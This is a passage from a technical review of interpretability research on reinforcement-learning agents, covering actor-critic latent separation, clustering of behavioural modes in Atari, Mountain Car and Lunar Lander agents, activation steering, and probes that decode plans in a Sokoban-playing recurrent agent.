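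Norton examined all three active units in a frozen Pong agent. Two of them distinguished between actions. The third hardly did, but its activation correlated with the critic's value estimate, so Norton called it a value encoder. Removing that unit reduced the score from +19.4 to +7.4.

This label does not explain the drop. The critic does not help choose actions during a test, so the third unit must have affected the score through the actor. Its correlation with value was almost the same as that of one of the other two units (0.516 and 0.513). Norton assessed how well each unit distinguished actions on its own, and the third may matter only in combination with the others. Because the actor and critic share FC1, this layer alone cannot show which of them depends on a given unit.

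### Why the actor and critic might need different latents

Sharing an extractor saves computation, and SB3 does it by default for PPO on images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual objection, interference between the actor's and critic's training signals. The actor needs features for choosing actions and the critic needs features for predicting reward, so their updates to the shared weights can conflict.

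Giving the actor and critic separate networks can have a large effect on scores. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) tested agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. On levels the agents had not seen in training, separate networks raised the average score over ten seeds from 3.7 to 17.8 in BigFish and from 24.9 to 36.4 in StarPilot. In FruitBot, the average rose only from 26.2 to 28.6. The actor in the separate-network agents also learned to predict the advantage of each action, so separation may not account for all of the gain.

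Garcin and colleagues propose a stronger explanation than interference. They argue that the best latent for the actor usually differs from the best one for the critic, and that a shared extractor generally cannot provide both. They define the best latent as the one with the fewest distinct values that still allows the lowest possible loss.

In their example, an agent on an assembly line earns a reward for each part it correctly accepts or rejects, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. Suppose every line has four parts, each with a 50% chance of being defective, and the agent makes no mistakes. The ideal actor latent again has two values, but the agent's future reward depends only on how many parts are left, so the ideal critic latent counts down from four to one.

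| | Ideal actor latent | Ideal critic latent |
|---|---|---|
| Content | accept or reject | number of parts left |
| Information about the action, I((Z,Z′);A) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about future reward, I(Z;V) | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Information about the next latent, I(Z;Z′) | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

Unlike the actor latent, the critic latent determines its successor completely, since three parts left always follows four.

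An actor that received only the critic's countdown could not tell good parts from defective ones. According to Garcin and colleagues, its best policy would be to reject everything, since accepting a defective part would end the episode.

The fourth measure, I(Z;L), measures how much information the latent contains about which training level the agent is in. If some lines have four parts and others have two, a countdown at four occurs only on the longer lines, so the critic's latent tends to identify the level. The actor's latent contains only a little information about the level, for instance when one line has many more defective parts than another and "reject" is therefore more common there. Garcin and colleagues prove that even an ideal actor latent can contain some level information for this reason.

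### What separated actors and critics encode

Garcin and colleagues then measured the latents of trained agents on Procgen, using 200 training levels per game. The table shows how each measure changed in PPO when the actor and critic had separate extractors, relative to a shared one:

| Information about | Measure | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | I(Z;L) | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | I(Z;V) | +37% | +41% |
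| Action taken | I((Z,Z′);A) | +23% | −48% |
| Next latent | I(Z;Z′) | −96% | +324% |

Three of the four rows match the assembly-line example. The separated actor had more information about actions, less about the level, and almost none about the next latent. The critic's information about actions fell, while its information about the level and the next latent rose.

Value is an exception to this pattern. In theory, the actor doesn't need to know how much reward is still to come, but its information about future reward rose almost as much as the critic's. Relative to the same shared agent, the critic ended with only about 3% more value information than the actor, but 69% more level information.

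The largest percentages also need some caution, because they may reflect small absolute changes. Garcin and colleagues plot I(Z;Z′) on a scale from 0 to about 0.6. If the critic was near the top of that scale after an increase of 324%, the shared latent started at about 0.14. The estimates also come from samples of 4,096 timesteps of high-dimensional activations, where the nearest-neighbour method is least reliable.

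The shared and separated agents also differed in how many passes they made over each batch during training. The shared PPO agents made three passes. In the separated agents, the actor made one pass and the critic nine. More passes give a network more opportunity to memorise its training levels, so this difference may explain part of the gap in level information.

Network size is a less likely explanation for the separated agents' better scores. Two extractors have twice as many parameters as one, but Garcin and colleagues found that separated agents still outperformed shared agents even when the shared agents had four times as many parameters.

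### Level information and generalisation

The actor's level information matters because it appears in the bound described earlier, which limits how far the return can drop on new levels. Garcin and colleagues derive this bound from a 2020 result by Bertrán and colleagues, which has the same form but uses the information that the whole policy contains about the training levels. The head computes the action from z alone, so the policy cannot contain more of this information than z does, and I(Z;L) can replace the policy's information in the bound.

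For their agents, the bound is too loose to explain much. With 200 equally frequent levels, a latent that always identified the level would have I(Z;L) = ln 200 = 5.3 nats, and the bound would be 0.23 D, where D is the range of possible values. Since the bound is proportional to the square root of I(Z;L), the actor's 20% reduction in I(Z;L) lowers it by only 11%.

Results for a second algorithm, phasic policy gradient (PPG), also complicate the link. PPG alternates ordinary PPO training with phases in which the actor's extractor learns to predict value from a much larger collection of data. PPG outperformed PPO, although its separated actor extracted 75% of the level information in the observations, while PPO's separated actor extracted 52%.

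Garcin and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing two kinds of value information. For any quantity Y,

I(Z;Y) = I(Z;Y|L) + [I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|Y)]

The first term is the information z carries about Y within a given level, and the bracket is the part that depends on identifying the level. In a platform game, knowing that the exit is close helps on any level, but recognising level 17 and knowing its rewards are high doesn't help on a new one. When Garcin and colleagues varied how much data PPG used in its value phases, performance improved only with large and varied batches. They suggest that the actor learns the first kind of information from such batches, and that this matters more than whether the information is about value, dynamics or something else.

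They also tested whether a good latent should be Markov, meaning that the current latent and action are enough to predict the next latent. They proved that a latent is Markov if it keeps all the information that the full states contain about both the action taken and the next state. But separation moved the measures of these two kinds of information in opposite directions in both networks, and their sum did not correlate significantly with performance, so a good latent does not have to be Markov.

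### Are separate extractors always better?

Other studies support the view that critics and actors learn differently, but they disagree on how much separating them helps. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures how many independent directions each training update's changes span. In several Procgen games, this number was much lower early in training for actors that received no training signal from the critic. The number was highest for the separate critics. So the critic's signal affects how an actor learns as well as what its final latent contains.

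According to *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025), separate extractors sometimes improve performance only slightly unless the agent also collects data from many copies of the environment at once. This fits the PPG result, where varied data also mattered. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate networks for a task outside video games. It argues that predicting value requires details of each problem that would make a shared policy overfit.

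### How the critic affects exploration

The rise in the actor's value information needs an explanation, because in separated PPO the actor is never trained to predict value and shares no weights with the critic. The critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates.

Garcin and colleagues considered two possible routes. The critic might lead the actor towards situations that are informative about value, so that the actor's observations O contain more value information to begin with. Or the advantage estimates might teach the actor's extractor to pick out more of the value information that is there. To tell these apart, they calculated the share of the available information that the actor's latent keeps:

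share = I(Z;V) / I(O;V), with a maximum of 1

This share was 89% in shared agents and 90% in separated ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The actor therefore extracted about the same proportion of the value information in both cases, but the separated agents' observations contained more of it. This supports the first explanation, that the critic changed which observations the agent collected.

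An experiment on the critic gives similar evidence. Garcin and colleagues added a training objective called MICo, which makes distances between the critic's latent representations reflect differences in value. In most cases, the agents then collected observations with more information about value and about the next observation, even though MICo did not act directly on the actor.

Data collection may not be the full explanation. When MICo was applied to PPO's critic, the actor's latent also kept a larger share of the available level information, 60% instead of 52%. The observations contained about as much level information as before, so the actor's extractor must have been processing them differently.

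The critic's influence was often harmful. MICo improved the critic's latent for predicting value but generally lowered the agent's score, because the agent gathered data that suited value prediction more than finding the best policy. Training the actor to predict advantages as well had no noticeable effect by itself. Combined with MICo on the critic, it raised performance sharply and reduced the value information in the observations. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the advantage objective cancelled the critic's bias.

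In other settings, the critic's influence on exploration is useful. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that have to reach a specified goal. Once an agent reaches the goal, training makes the critic's representations of the states along the way more similar to its representation of the goal. The agent can then follow these states back to the goal in later episodes.

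## Do different regions of the latent space correspond to different behaviours?

Another way to study z is to divide the latent space into regions and compare what the agent does in each. The policy head determines which action the agent favours at each point. In a CartPole policy with a linear head, for example, the points where d · z + c = 0 form a flat boundary, and the agent favours pushing right on one side and left on the other. Researchers are usually interested in behaviours that last many timesteps, such as digging a tunnel or slowing a descent. These depend on how the environment responds as well as on the policy. Remman and colleagues use the term "behavioural mode" for a region of latent space together with the behaviour that occurs there.

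### Stages of play in three Atari games

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, looked for regions of the latent space that correspond to different behaviours in DQN agents. For each game, they recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and used t-SNE to place the states on a map. They coloured the map by facts about the game, such as the direction of the ball, and looked at the screens in each cluster to work out what the agent was doing.

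In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball gets trapped above the wall. Three of the clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was complete, then moved to clusters that differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. Another cluster contained states in which a bug had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these states high values, as it did after finishing a tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as evidence that the latent reflects the dynamics of the game and not only the pixels.

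In Seaquest, the player's submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for air. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine was carrying a diver. The second division matched a difference in behaviour, because the agent had learned not to surface fully without a diver. But the agent had not learned the value of divers. It sometimes shot at them and never collected more than two, although the large reward requires six.

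Zahavy and colleagues then turned the clusters into a simpler decision process. Each cluster became one state, and each move between clusters became one long action, called a skill. They found the clusters with a version of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Their version also considered the timesteps just before and after each point, so successive moments tended to fall in the same cluster. Transition probabilities among 15 to 25 clusters are much easier to read than a record of 120,000 states.

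They also built 10,000 such models from random clusters, and none scored better than the chosen model. This was an easy test, because the scoring favoured clusters that were compact, lasted a long time and had few exits, and any method that groups similar screens would probably beat random clusters. They clustered the t-SNE coordinates and the value estimate rather than the 512 activations, so any distortion of distances in the t-SNE map carried over to the clusters.

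In a second experiment, Zahavy and colleagues tested whether movement between clusters could predict a bad game. They estimated one set of transition probabilities from the best training episodes and another from the worst. In 60 new episodes, they "ejected" the agent as soon as its transitions looked more like those of the worst episodes. The average reward of the remaining episodes was 36% higher than the average for all 60 in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pacman. The path through the clusters therefore contains some information about how an episode will end. However, no other player took over after an ejection, so the average rose because bad games were left out, not because the agent played better.

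Analyses of this kind are now common enough that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives DQN latent spaces their own category. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, found similar stages in an actor that swings up a pole and balances it. When they switched off groups of units and the agent failed, its activations left their usual paths. But the failure itself may partly explain this change, because a falling pole also gives the network unfamiliar observations.

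### Similar screens or similar behaviour?

An Atari game has the same scenery every time, and moments in the same stage of play look alike. In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in a regular order, so each stage had its own pattern of missing bricks. A network that only grouped similar pictures would produce clusters that matched the stages.

*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) raised this objection and used four Procgen games instead, because their levels look different each time. Its t-SNE map of nearly 25,000 states from an ordinary PPO agent in CoinRun showed no clear clusters.

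They then added a clustering module to the agent and trained it together with the policy. A small network reduces the features to two numbers while trying to preserve the distances between points. The module assigns each point to the nearest of eight centres and passes that centre's number back to the policy. With the module, the agents scored about as well as before, and their states formed clearly separated clusters.

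In Ninja, a game of jumping between ledges, one cluster contained moments when the agent was walking along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. Fifteen people watched clips grouped by cluster and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the clips in each cluster showed the same skill. The average ratings for three games were between 4.1 and 4.3. The raters did not compare these clusters with any other grouping of the clips.

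The clusters also helped explain a mistake the agent made in Ninja. In one cluster, the agent usually walked to the right edge of the level and touched the mushroom that earns the reward. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the agent entered this cluster when the wall at the right edge came into view, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode with no mushroom in view, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time and stayed in the cluster throughout. The label "approaching the mushroom" would have described the usual result but not what triggered the behaviour.

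Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning naturally produces clusters of this kind. Their comparison gives little support for this, since the ordinary agent had no visible clusters, and they acknowledge that training the module makes the clusters denser. Their design would make a more direct test easy, because the policy receives the cluster number as an input. A researcher could change that number, leave the screen unchanged and see whether the agent behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues do not report trying this.

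Researchers can also find behavioural stages without using the latent. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) identified phases in the gait of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from the sequence of observed states. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) extended the approach to several environments and added the action, the next state and the next action to the clustered data. Such clusters can serve as an observation-based baseline that clusters in z would have to beat.

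*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a separate model to imitate the actions in each cluster, and could then assign actions to clusters with high accuracy. This confirms that the agent acts differently in different clusters but, like any check against recorded actions, it does not show that a difference in the representation causes the difference in action.

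### Inconsistent modes in Mountain Car

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) used latent clusters to look for mistakes in a policy. In the task, Mountain Car, a car in a valley must reach the top of the hill on the right. If it is moving too slowly, it must first back up the left hill to gain energy. The agent observes only the car's position and velocity. Remman and Lekkas changed the reward to −1 per step and +100 at the goal, so the total is 100 minus the number of steps before the car arrives.

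They trained a SAC agent, ran it from 100 different starting states, and recorded the 64 activations before the last layer. The first 13 principal components accounted for about 99.9% of the variance, so they used PaCMAP to reduce the latents to 13 dimensions. (These 13 straight directions contain a curved surface of at most two dimensions, since the network computed z from just two numbers.)

The TRACLUS algorithm was used to cluster whole stretches of movement instead of single points. It cuts each latent trajectory into line segments wherever the direction changes sharply, then groups segments that are close together and point in similar directions. In the original 64 dimensions, this gave 17 clusters, some of which mixed different behaviours. One cluster included the car accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left.

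After the reduction to 13 dimensions, the data formed 42 clusters, and the behaviour within each was generally more uniform. Remman and Lekkas attribute the improvement to PaCMAP, but dividing the same data into more than twice as many clusters would tend to make each one more uniform anyway, and they did not compare the two methods with equal numbers of clusters.

Two clusters still contained inconsistent behaviour, both near the boundary where the car has just enough energy to reach the goal directly. In the first, the car accelerated right as if to climb straight to the goal. In one trajectory it did so, but in another it soon began accelerating left and rolled back. In the second, the car was switching its direction of acceleration. It then went straight to the goal in one trajectory but went up the left hill first in another.

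Remman and Lekkas suspected that the policy had misjudged the car's dynamics in these regions, so they forced it to start with different actions:

| Starting position and velocity | Forced actions | Total reward before | Total reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35, moving right at 0.028 | full acceleration left for 1 step | 17 | 22 |
| −0.70, at rest | full acceleration right for 3 steps | 37 | 41 |

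The car reached the goal five steps sooner in the first case and four steps sooner in the second.

Different outcomes within a cluster don't by themselves show that the policy made a mistake, because a perfect driver would also go straight up from some starting states and back up first from others where the car was only slightly slower. The better results with forced actions are stronger evidence that the policy had chosen badly. But they come from one episode per region, and Remman and Lekkas used their own knowledge of the task to choose the new actions. They acknowledge that in such a simple environment, they could have used the same knowledge to find the mistakes by examining the car's behaviour. They also changed only the actions, so the experiment does not test whether the activations in a cluster produce the behaviour seen there.

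### Moving a lunar lander towards a point in latent space

Later that year, Remman and colleagues tried to move an agent from one behavioural mode to another. They trained two SAC policies, A and B, on a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power. The policies averaged rewards of 135 and 206, and an episode counts as solved at 200. They defined the latent as the output of every layer except the last, which gave 64 numbers for policy A and 128 for policy B.

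For each policy, they chose a failed episode and a successful one that began close together in latent space. They took a point z* from later in the successful episode as the target. An optimiser then searched for a sequence of engine commands that would solve

minimise the length of z* − f(x at step T)

where f is the network up to the latent, x is the physical state of the lander, and T is the last step of the planned sequence. The commands had to stay within the limits of the engines, and the optimiser used equations of motion to predict where they would take the lander. Remman and colleagues then applied the commands in the failed episode.

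In the first case, policy A never fired the main engine and the lander fell to the ground. The successful episode began with the lander closer to upright. The optimiser's commands fired the main engine to slow the fall and ran the side engine at full power, which would have reduced the tilt. In the second case, policy B hovered without landing while its latent cycled through four regions of the PaCMAP map. Remman and colleagues also ran both experiments in reverse, starting from the successful episode with a target from the failed one.

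| Experiment | Policy alone | With the optimiser's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, towards success | −115 | +241 |
| Policy B, towards success | −58 | +228 |
| Policy A, towards failure | +245 | −116 |
| Policy B, towards failure | +233 | −79 |

In the reverse runs, policy A's lander crashed and policy B got stuck as it had in the failed episode. Remman and colleagues conclude that they had changed the agent's behavioural mode.

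### Was it the latent or the lander's position?

The optimiser's commands replaced the policy's actions and so changed the lander's physical state. A lander that is upright and falling slowly is easier to land, regardless of the network's latent space. The large changes in reward could therefore come entirely from the changes in physical state.

The reduced CartPole network from earlier shows why the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. In that network, z is (1, 0) only when the pole is falling to the right. Suppose the pole is falling to the left and an optimiser must reach z = (1, 0). Since z depends only on the observation, the optimiser has to swing the pole over until it is falling to the right. The policy then pushes right, as it always does in that situation. Anyone with a list of the policy's inputs and actions could have predicted this without knowing about z.

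The reverse experiments have the same weakness, because the optimiser can put a lander in a bad physical state as easily as in a good one.

A control experiment could use the same starting state, optimiser and number of steps, but minimise differences in position, speed and angle from the physical state that produced z*. If the policy then landed just as well, the latent target would have added nothing. If latent targets gave better landings, even when the lander ended up no closer to the target physically, this would suggest that latent distance reflects which physical differences matter to the policy. That is possible, since a network can discard differences that do not affect its actions. The result would depend on how the researcher weighted position against angle. Latent distance also has arbitrary weights, because it counts all 64 or 128 dimensions equally, including any that the policy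 head ignores.

A more direct test would change z without repositioning the lander. Changing z once would affect only one action, because the network computes a new z from each new observation. Holding z at z* would not work either, because the engines would then fire with the same average power at every step. To test whether a region of latent space produces a pattern of behaviour, a researcher would have to shift z repeatedly while letting it respond to new observations.

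It is also hard to know how often the method would work. Remman and colleagues report only two pairs of episodes, and they chose policies that did well on average but sometimes failed badly. They removed the random variation in the main engine and the random push at the start of each episode, so the optimiser could plan for a fully predictable lander.

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same problem on a smaller scale. In a test it describes as causal validation, the researchers moved a lander from the right of the pad to the left. The activation of one unit fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine. But moving the lander can change the activation of every unit that depends on its position, so the test does not show that this unit caused the switch.

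### Changing the activations directly

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, changed the activations of feed-forward policies without first moving the agent. In their simplest experiment, an agent can cross a small grid to a goal by an upper or a lower route. It had learned only to reach the goal, and they tried to make it prefer one route.

One standard method is to average the activations recorded on each route and add the difference between the two averages at every step. This pushes the latent from one region towards the other, which is close to what mode switching is supposed to mean. Poupart and colleagues compared this with a random vector, with two more elaborate methods based on examples of each route, and with their own method, which uses gradients. The table gives the percentage of runs that took the desired route:

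| Change to the activations | Steered to the upper route | Steered to the lower route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Difference between route averages | 41% | 52% |
| Gradient vector | 82% | 83% |

The difference between the averages worked no better than a random vector. At the fork, the agent has the same observation whichever way it is about to go, so the latent is also the same. The two averages differ only because the agent passes through different squares after the fork. The regions for "upper route" and "lower route" therefore reflect where the agent has gone, and moving z from one to the other does not make it choose differently.

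The gradient method starts from the actions. It calculates how a small change in the activations would alter the log-probability of each recorded action, multiplies this by the reward that followed, and averages the results. For a policy with two actions and a linear head, the calculation is short. If "up" has a probability of 0.43, the gradient for "up" is 0.57 d and the gradient for "down" is −0.43 d, where d is again the difference between the head's two sets of weights. With a reward of +1 for going up and −1 for going down, the average is

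0.43 × 0.57 d + 0.57 × 0.43 d = 0.49 d

The resulting vector points along d, the only direction that affects the choice.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the gradient method changed both hidden layers, while the others changed only the second. This does not affect the argument about the fork, which applies to any layer of a feed-forward network. The experiment shows that moving between two clusters does not necessarily switch the behaviour, even when each cluster matches a different behaviour.

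The gradient method also changed longer patterns of play. In a simulated football game, Poupart and colleagues used it to increase passing in a team that rarely passed. Completed passes rose from an average of 6 per match to 30, while a random vector that changed the action probabilities by a similar amount gave an average of 5.6. The number of passes varied a lot between matches, with a standard deviation of 16. A constant shift in the activations can therefore change behaviour over a whole match. However, Poupart and colleagues did not find the shift by looking for clusters, and they caution that its effect does not establish what it represents.

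*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) pushes activations towards the region of successful runs in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. When a steered robot succeeded, its average activations had moved towards those of earlier successes. When it failed, they had moved only partway or returned to the pattern of earlier failures. The paper presents this as evidence that the regions are linked to carrying out the task. But a succeeding robot also receives camera images like those from other successful runs, so its activations would probably be similar in any case. In the grid experiment, COAST was one of the two more elaborate methods, and it raised the share of upper routes only from 43% to 49%.

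Recurrent networks make such tests easier, because a change to the hidden state h can persist from step to step. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) took the hidden state a navigation policy had reached after settling into a solution and inserted it into new episodes. The most common time to settle fell from about 250 steps to 50. It stayed at 50 when the researchers kept only the dimensions selected by a correlation analysis and randomised the rest. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed an agent's route in Sokoban by adding vectors to its activations.

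The most direct test of switching between clusters comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) studies recurrent networks trained to imitate systems that jump at random between a few hidden states. The activations formed clusters, and a small group of "kick neurons" seemed to move the network from one cluster to another. In runs with the same starting point and identical random input, silencing the kick neurons stopped the switching, and amplifying them made the network overshoot the opposite cluster. Changing a different set of neurons left the switching intact. These networks had no environment that could respond to their outputs, whereas in Lunar Lander any change to z would soon make the lander's path diverge. A similar experiment there would therefore also need a comparison with random changes that alter the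 actions by the same amount.

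## Does the latent state contain plans and goals before the agent acts on them?

The activations could not be used to predict which route the agent would take at the fork in Poupart and colleagues' grid, because the feed-forward policy sampled the route only when the agent reached the fork. A recurrent policy could work out a route over several timesteps, store it in its hidden state and then follow it. If it does, a researcher should be able to read the route from the hidden state before the agent moves, and change the route by changing that state. The most detailed evidence that this happens comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

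### Sokoban and the DRC agent

The levels in these studies are 8-by-8 grids of floor and walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square at a time, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The agent cannot pull, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Because the agent observes the whole board and nothing in the game is random, it does not need to remember past observations, but it can use its memory to continue a long calculation from one timestep to the next.

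The DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues designed in 2019, is the recurrent agent without a world model from Chung and colleagues' comparison. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM with a memory laid out like a picture. Each of the DRC's three ConvLSTM layers stores 32 numbers in its cell state for every square of the board, and updates them using the numbers at neighbouring squares. A channel is one of these 32 numbers taken across the whole board. The network runs all three layers three times per timestep, in passes called ticks, so nine layers of computation precede every action. Every square also receives a pooled summary of each layer, which lets information cross the board quickly.

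After the last tick, a fully connected layer outputs the usual z, which is the input to the policy head and the value head. But z needs to contain only what matters for the next action and the value, so researchers looking for plans have studied the recurrent memory before this layer, which has 3 × 8 × 8 × 32 = 6,144 numbers in its cell states.

Researchers give the DRC extra computation by making it stand still for the first few timesteps. These pauses, known as thinking steps, add ticks on the same board and let the agent solve more levels. This does not prove that the agent plans, because other kinds of slow computation could also benefit from the extra ticks.

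### Probes for future moves and pushes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC agent that had trained for 250 million timesteps and solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

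They guessed that a network laid out like the board would store its plan square by square, and gave every square two labels:

- The agent label states whether the agent will step onto the square again in this episode and, if so, from which side it will next arrive.
- The box label states whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

Each label takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or "never". Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right and then one square down. The box label is "right" for the box's current square and the next one, "down" for the square after that, and "never" elsewhere. The labels describe what the agent went on to do, so researchers can assign them only after the episode.

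The smallest probes predicted a square's label from the 32 numbers at that square in one layer, using 160 weights. Larger probes used the surrounding 3-by-3 patch. Baseline probes received the same squares of the raw observation. Since most squares are labelled "never", Bush and colleagues scored the probes by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, averages the results over the five labels, and has a maximum of 1.

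| Probe input | Agent label | Box label |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline was bound to do badly because its input was only the contents of a single square, such as "empty floor". It predicted "never" almost everywhere. Even the 3-by-3 baseline's input left out boxes and targets elsewhere on the board, whereas the network's memory at each square already included information from far away. The table therefore shows that the network had gathered information about each square's future and stored it at that square, but not how the network computed it.

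Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the agent's action one to ten timesteps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes on the whole observation. The agent seems to store its plan as a map of arrows instead. Where paths cross, the map doesn't show which one the agent will follow first. If they had tested only for a list, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

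### How the decoded plan changes before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues decoded the labels after every tick to watch plans form. In 1,000 episodes, they made the agent stand still for five timesteps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded labels predicted what the agent later did with steadily greater accuracy, although the board had not changed.

In levels designed for the purpose, arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once. Some routes were later replaced. In one level, the first decoded plan was for the agent to push a box down into a corridor towards the nearest target. This was the shortest route, but the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. The agent also formed routes when the researchers added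 boxes, opened or closed walls during an episode, or removed the agent from the board.

Bush and colleagues interpret this as a parallel search from both ends that evaluates and revises routes. The example pictures fit that description, but they are hand-picked and do not show why an arrow disappears.

### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs with their rotations and reflections. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

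To discourage the short route, the researchers added the probe's 32 weights for "never" to the memory at squares along it. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They repeated the "never" changes at every timestep, and the directional change until the agent had acted on it. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar size.

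| Levels solved by the long route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well on the agent's route. In layer 3, their success rate had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five probes, so at least one must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Almost any disturbance on the short path may sometimes make the agent leave it. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing, because random changes there hardly ever produced the long route.

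Bush and colleagues also compared 50 checkpoints from early in training. The better the probes worked on a checkpoint, the more additional levels the agent could solve when given thinking steps. This correlation comes from one training run, in which many abilities improve together, but it links the decoded labels to something the agent can do.

### Hard levels and pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on the hardest levels of the standard collection, where greedy play fails. The probes used the memory of all three layers at a square and reached F1 scores of 0.86 for boxes and 0.72 for the agent. The box probe could predict at least 90% of pushes 50 timesteps in advance.

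Their interventions adjusted the size of the change to the situation. If p is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction and h is the memory at a square, they set

new h = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / |p|²

which is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α. For example, with p = (3, 4), h = (1, 1) and α = 30, the score starts at 7. The formula adds 0.92 × p, giving h = (3.76, 4.68) and a score of 30. If the score is already above α, nothing changes.

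At ordinary moments in hard levels, this intervention sent the box in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases, and the agent in only 7.1%. Many of the requested pushes would have got a box stuck, and the network tended not to make those. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, though three attempts also make a chance success more likely.

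Intervening with the agent probe redirected the agent in over 90% of cases in the levels Bush and colleagues designed, but in at most 21% of cases in the tests by Taufeeque and colleagues. The tests were very different. Bush and colleagues repeatedly changed several squares, in levels where both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square, so the rest of the stored route conflicted with the change. When they stopped intervening, the network usually returned to a better plan.

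They also found a behaviour that is hard to explain without some form of lengthy computation. The agent sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box, although every step cost reward. Most of these cycles began in the first five timesteps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps in cycles with other steps from the same point in an episode:

| | In cycles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
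| F1 of the decoded plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tended to walk in cycles when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster during these cycles. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with standing still for the same number of steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The cycles mattered mainly because they gave the network more ticks.

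### Reading the plan from single channels

A probe combines 32 or more numbers, some of which may only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and labelled 59 of them "path channels". In a channel for pushing right, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels represent the agent's own moves, and some combine several directions.

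The agent also has separate channels for the near and the distant future. If one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down, a short-term channel stores "right" and a long-term channel stores "down". Once the first box has passed, "down" moves to a short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' box label records only the next push, so it would have missed the second push.

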